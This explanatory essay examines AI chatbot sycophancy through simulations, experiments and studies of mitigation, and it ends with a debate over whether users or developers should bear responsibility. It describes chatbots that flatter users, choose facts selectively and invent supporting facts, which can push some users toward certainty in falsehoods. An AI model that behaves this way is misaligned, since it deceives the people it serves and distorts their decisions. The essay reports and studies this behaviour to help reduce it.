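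1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident in one view, she states that view with a probability of 70%.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks at random. When it is sycophantic, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents a fact if neither of the real ones will do.
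4. The user updates her confidence.

A fact that supports one view is 1.5 times as likely to appear if that view is true (60/40), so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. After $n$ more facts for a view than against it, odds that began even have become

$$1.5^{n} : 1$$

Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became more than 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. A lead of eleven facts for the falsehood gives odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and a lead of twelve gives about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, so she needs a lead of twelve. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever reaching that lead is $(0.4/0.6)^{12}$, which is less than 1%.

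The study covered 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. A naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but has to work out from the conversation how often this one flatters.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that may invent facts | The risk rises with sycophancy and reaches 50% when every reply is sycophantic | The risk is much lower, but still above an impartial chatbot's when 10 to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
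| Chatbot that tells only truths | The risk is lower than with invented facts, but still rises with sycophancy | The risk is lower than for the naive user, but above an impartial chatbot's once 20% of replies are sycophantic |

The figure in the first cell is 50% because a chatbot that always invents support gives the user no information about the world. It supports whichever view she happens to voice early on, so she voices that view more often and gets more support for it. Half of such users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, all for equally bad reasons.

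A chatbot that tells only truths can still flatter a user by choosing which ones to tell. When the user states the false view, the chatbot can support it if at least one of its two facts does, which has a probability of $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$. An impartial chatbot would give the user a fact supporting the false view only 40% of the time. These settings imply that a truthful chatbot that always flatters would make about 15% of naive users nearly certain of the false view.

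Knowing about sycophancy helps a user discount a chatbot that agrees with everything. If more than about half of its replies are sycophantic, she quickly recognises the pattern, and the risk falls again. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to deal with. When it agrees with her several times in a row, she may be right or it may be flattering her, and she has only its replies to judge by. Ignoring everything it says would protect her but would also discard real information. An ideal reasoner therefore gives the replies some weight, and an unlucky run of them can still mislead her. Selective truths are harder to detect than inventions, so the chatbot that told only truths was more dangerous to the informed user than the one that made things up.

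Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. But she is worse off than a real person in one respect, because the chatbot is her only source of information. She can't ring a friend, open a new conversation or state an opinion she doesn't hold to see how the chatbot responds. The simulation is strong evidence that awareness alone isn't full protection, but it isn't evidence against tests that give the user new information.

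### Sycophantic advice that improved decisions

The largest piece of contrary evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with about 1,500 Americans. Each participant made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and what a taxpayer owes. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions without help and others after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes.

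The chatbot was sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet the conversation brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversation reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. If users had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, the two sides should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

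One reason is that slanted advice still contains information. Even if 62% of the considerations supported the participant, people deciding alone might have thought of few of the other 38%. Users may also allow for the slant, just as a diner who knows that a critic adds a star to every review can still learn from the ratings. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did, which fits this explanation, though frequent users differ from other people in many ways.

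Extra sycophancy still did some harm by cancelling the benefit of the advice. When the researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of considerations that supported it rose to 77%, and the two sides ended up about as far apart as people who had decided alone.

These findings conflict less with the others than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons.

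| Study | Comparison | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving chatbot | Quarrels | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot with or without a warning | Quarrels | The same two, and trust |
| Orchinik and Rand | Persuasive chatbot with or without a warning | Politics | Change of opinion |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chatbot or no chatbot | 30 decisions, many about money | The final choice |

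Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't show whether people would have apologised more if they had never consulted a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with not using one, which is more useful for someone deciding whether to ask AI at all, while Cheng and colleagues' comparison is closer to the choice between a flattering chatbot and a franker one.

The value of a chatbot's advice also depends on the subject. On tax schedules and investment, it has information the user lacks, and this can outweigh its slant. On a quarrel, it has only what the user has told it, so it can add much less. Dana's loan falls between the two. The chatbot may have a good deal of information about the costs of running a food van, but its only account of her brother comes from her.

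The two studies' outcomes aren't equivalent either. On questions of taste or values, people whose answers move closer together haven't necessarily decided better, since each may have started with the right answer for themselves. An average over brief conversations is also a poor guide to rare disasters in long ones. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, most users did fine at moderate levels of sycophancy, but a minority became certain of something false. A chatbot could therefore improve the average decision and still seriously harm a few people, so the two studies' findings are compatible.

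### Reading a warning and running a test

Warnings are hard to act on. The user has to work out how far to discount the advice, which the estimators in the coin-jar experiment did badly, and she has to notice when the warning applies to her. An active test, in which the user does something that changes the answer or produces a second one, makes both easier.

Chandra and colleagues' model shows how much this could help, although they didn't simulate it. Suppose that the user stops stating her real opinion and takes the two sides in turn. A truthful chatbot that always flatters will then give her a fact on the false side 64% of the time when she states the false view. When she states the true view, it will do so only if both facts support the falsehood, which happens 16% of the time ($0.4^2$). The average is

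$$\frac{0.64 + 0.16}{2} = 0.40$$

That is exactly the same rate as with an impartial chatbot. By asking for each side equally often, she cancelled out the chatbot's selection of facts without needing to know that it was sycophantic. If the chatbot invents facts, the inventions for the two sides cancel out, so she learns nothing but isn't misled. A real chatbot won't follow the model this neatly, and a real user may judge the facts for her own side less critically. The calculation still gives a good reason to ask for the opposing case every time, not just when something seems wrong.

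Restating a view as a question is easier still. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements of the same claim. It gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other models graded the replies for sycophancy. Questions produced almost none, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, sycophancy rose with the user's apparent certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced".

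Some of this gap is built into the comparison, because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Rephrasing an opinion as a question works for the same reason. Dana can write "Would lending my brother £8,000 be a sound decision?" instead of "I'm convinced that lending my brother £8,000 is the right thing to do." Similarly, one of the Reddit users got alarming answers after asking whether bananas were an allergen and mentioning feeling ill after eating one, but balanced answers after asking about the fruit's benefits and drawbacks.

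Many users tell the chatbot how to behave instead of rewording their questions. About 8% of the discussions that Noshin and colleagues analysed concerned custom instructions or prompts for reducing sycophancy. Telling a model "don't be sycophantic" works poorly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this instruction on disputes between the user and another person. The instruction made GPT-4.1 biased against the user and had little effect on a small open-weight model. AISI found that telling a model to restate the user's claim as a question before answering reduced sycophancy much more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

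In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in the six models they tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. A direct instruction against sycophancy helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. These results suggest that giving the chatbot a procedure to follow may work better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Dana could save an instruction such as "Before you answer, restate my view as a neutral question, then work out what you would say if I held the opposite view."

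Methods like these have a practical advantage over warnings because they change the answer before Dana reads it, so she doesn't have to notice any flattery or distrust the chatbot. She skips the first two of the three steps, where many people stop. But a neutral question works best in a new conversation. Asking questions isn't enough in one that has already gone wrong, as Allan Brooks found when he kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check.

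All of this evidence comes from testing models. The evidence that active tests help people is indirect and comes mostly from other kinds of checking. The lessons in lateral reading and the optional second opinions both had some success, perhaps because people had to practise a skill or go and get new information.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple trial. They would give participants a decision with a known best answer and a chatbot that leans towards whatever the participants say first. One group would see a warning, another would have to ask for the opposing case before deciding, and a third would get neither. The researchers would count good decisions in each group, then check a month later whether anyone still asked for the opposing case without being required to. The later check matters most, because users can easily skip a two-minute test.

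### Whether users or makers should carry the burden

Companies have mostly offered users advice. According to Noshin and colleagues, OpenAI recommends custom instructions and personality settings. Anthropic suggests neutral language, checking other sources, asking for accuracy, rephrasing questions, starting new conversations and talking to someone one trusts. The last suggestion is consistent with Ignatius's advice, and the evidence supports several of the others. But Noshin and colleagues judge the official guidance inadequate, and the Reddit users had worked out much of it themselves.

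Some lawmakers want chatbots to carry labels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two bills, California's Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots, which became law in October 2025, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B. They write that recent proposals focus on telling users that the chatbot is AI, and this was the label that had no detectable effect on anything they measured. It may still help people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person, which was an unlikely mistake in the experiment, but it appears to offer no protection against flattery. The New York bill goes beyond labels and, according to its title, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

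Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels could give a false sense of protection. A company that has warned its users with a label may also feel less obliged to fix the problem, much as the coin-jar advisers exaggerated more after disclosure.

The case for putting the burden on makers rests partly on Chandra and colleagues' result. If a perfect reasoner who knows about sycophancy can still spiral into delusion, it is unfair to treat real users' delusions as laziness. Makers can also protect people who will never run a test, including the users who are most absorbed and so least likely to test anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of users test their advice and that testing catches half of the bad counsel they receive. Unnoticed bad counsel then falls by 2.5%. A developer who made sycophantic replies 10% less common would do four times as much good.

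Market pressure seems unlikely to bring this about. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. They found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024, but no clear decline. Their participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, while Naveed and Fain's participants found an objective chatbot less satisfying than an ordinary one. Users seem fairly content with roughly the amount of flattery they get now, so companies have little commercial reason to offer less.

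Developers can't fix everything, however. Noshin and colleagues argue against removing sycophancy entirely, because some isolated or traumatised people say that validation helped them through a crisis. A developer can't always tell from a message whether someone needs comfort or correction. Even a perfectly frank chatbot would give Dana bad advice if she forgot to mention the earlier loan, and only she or someone who knows her could supply that fact.

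Developers could build in the most effective methods that users can apply, so the two sides of the dispute overlap more than they appear to. AISI suggests that developers have their models automatically restate the user's view as a question, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest models that offer several perspectives or ask questions before they validate anything. Dana would then get the benefit without learning a technique. A law could also regulate behaviour instead of labels, for example by requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots' verdicts follow a user's stated hope. Regulators would have to measure this in the consumer apps, because API results may differ.
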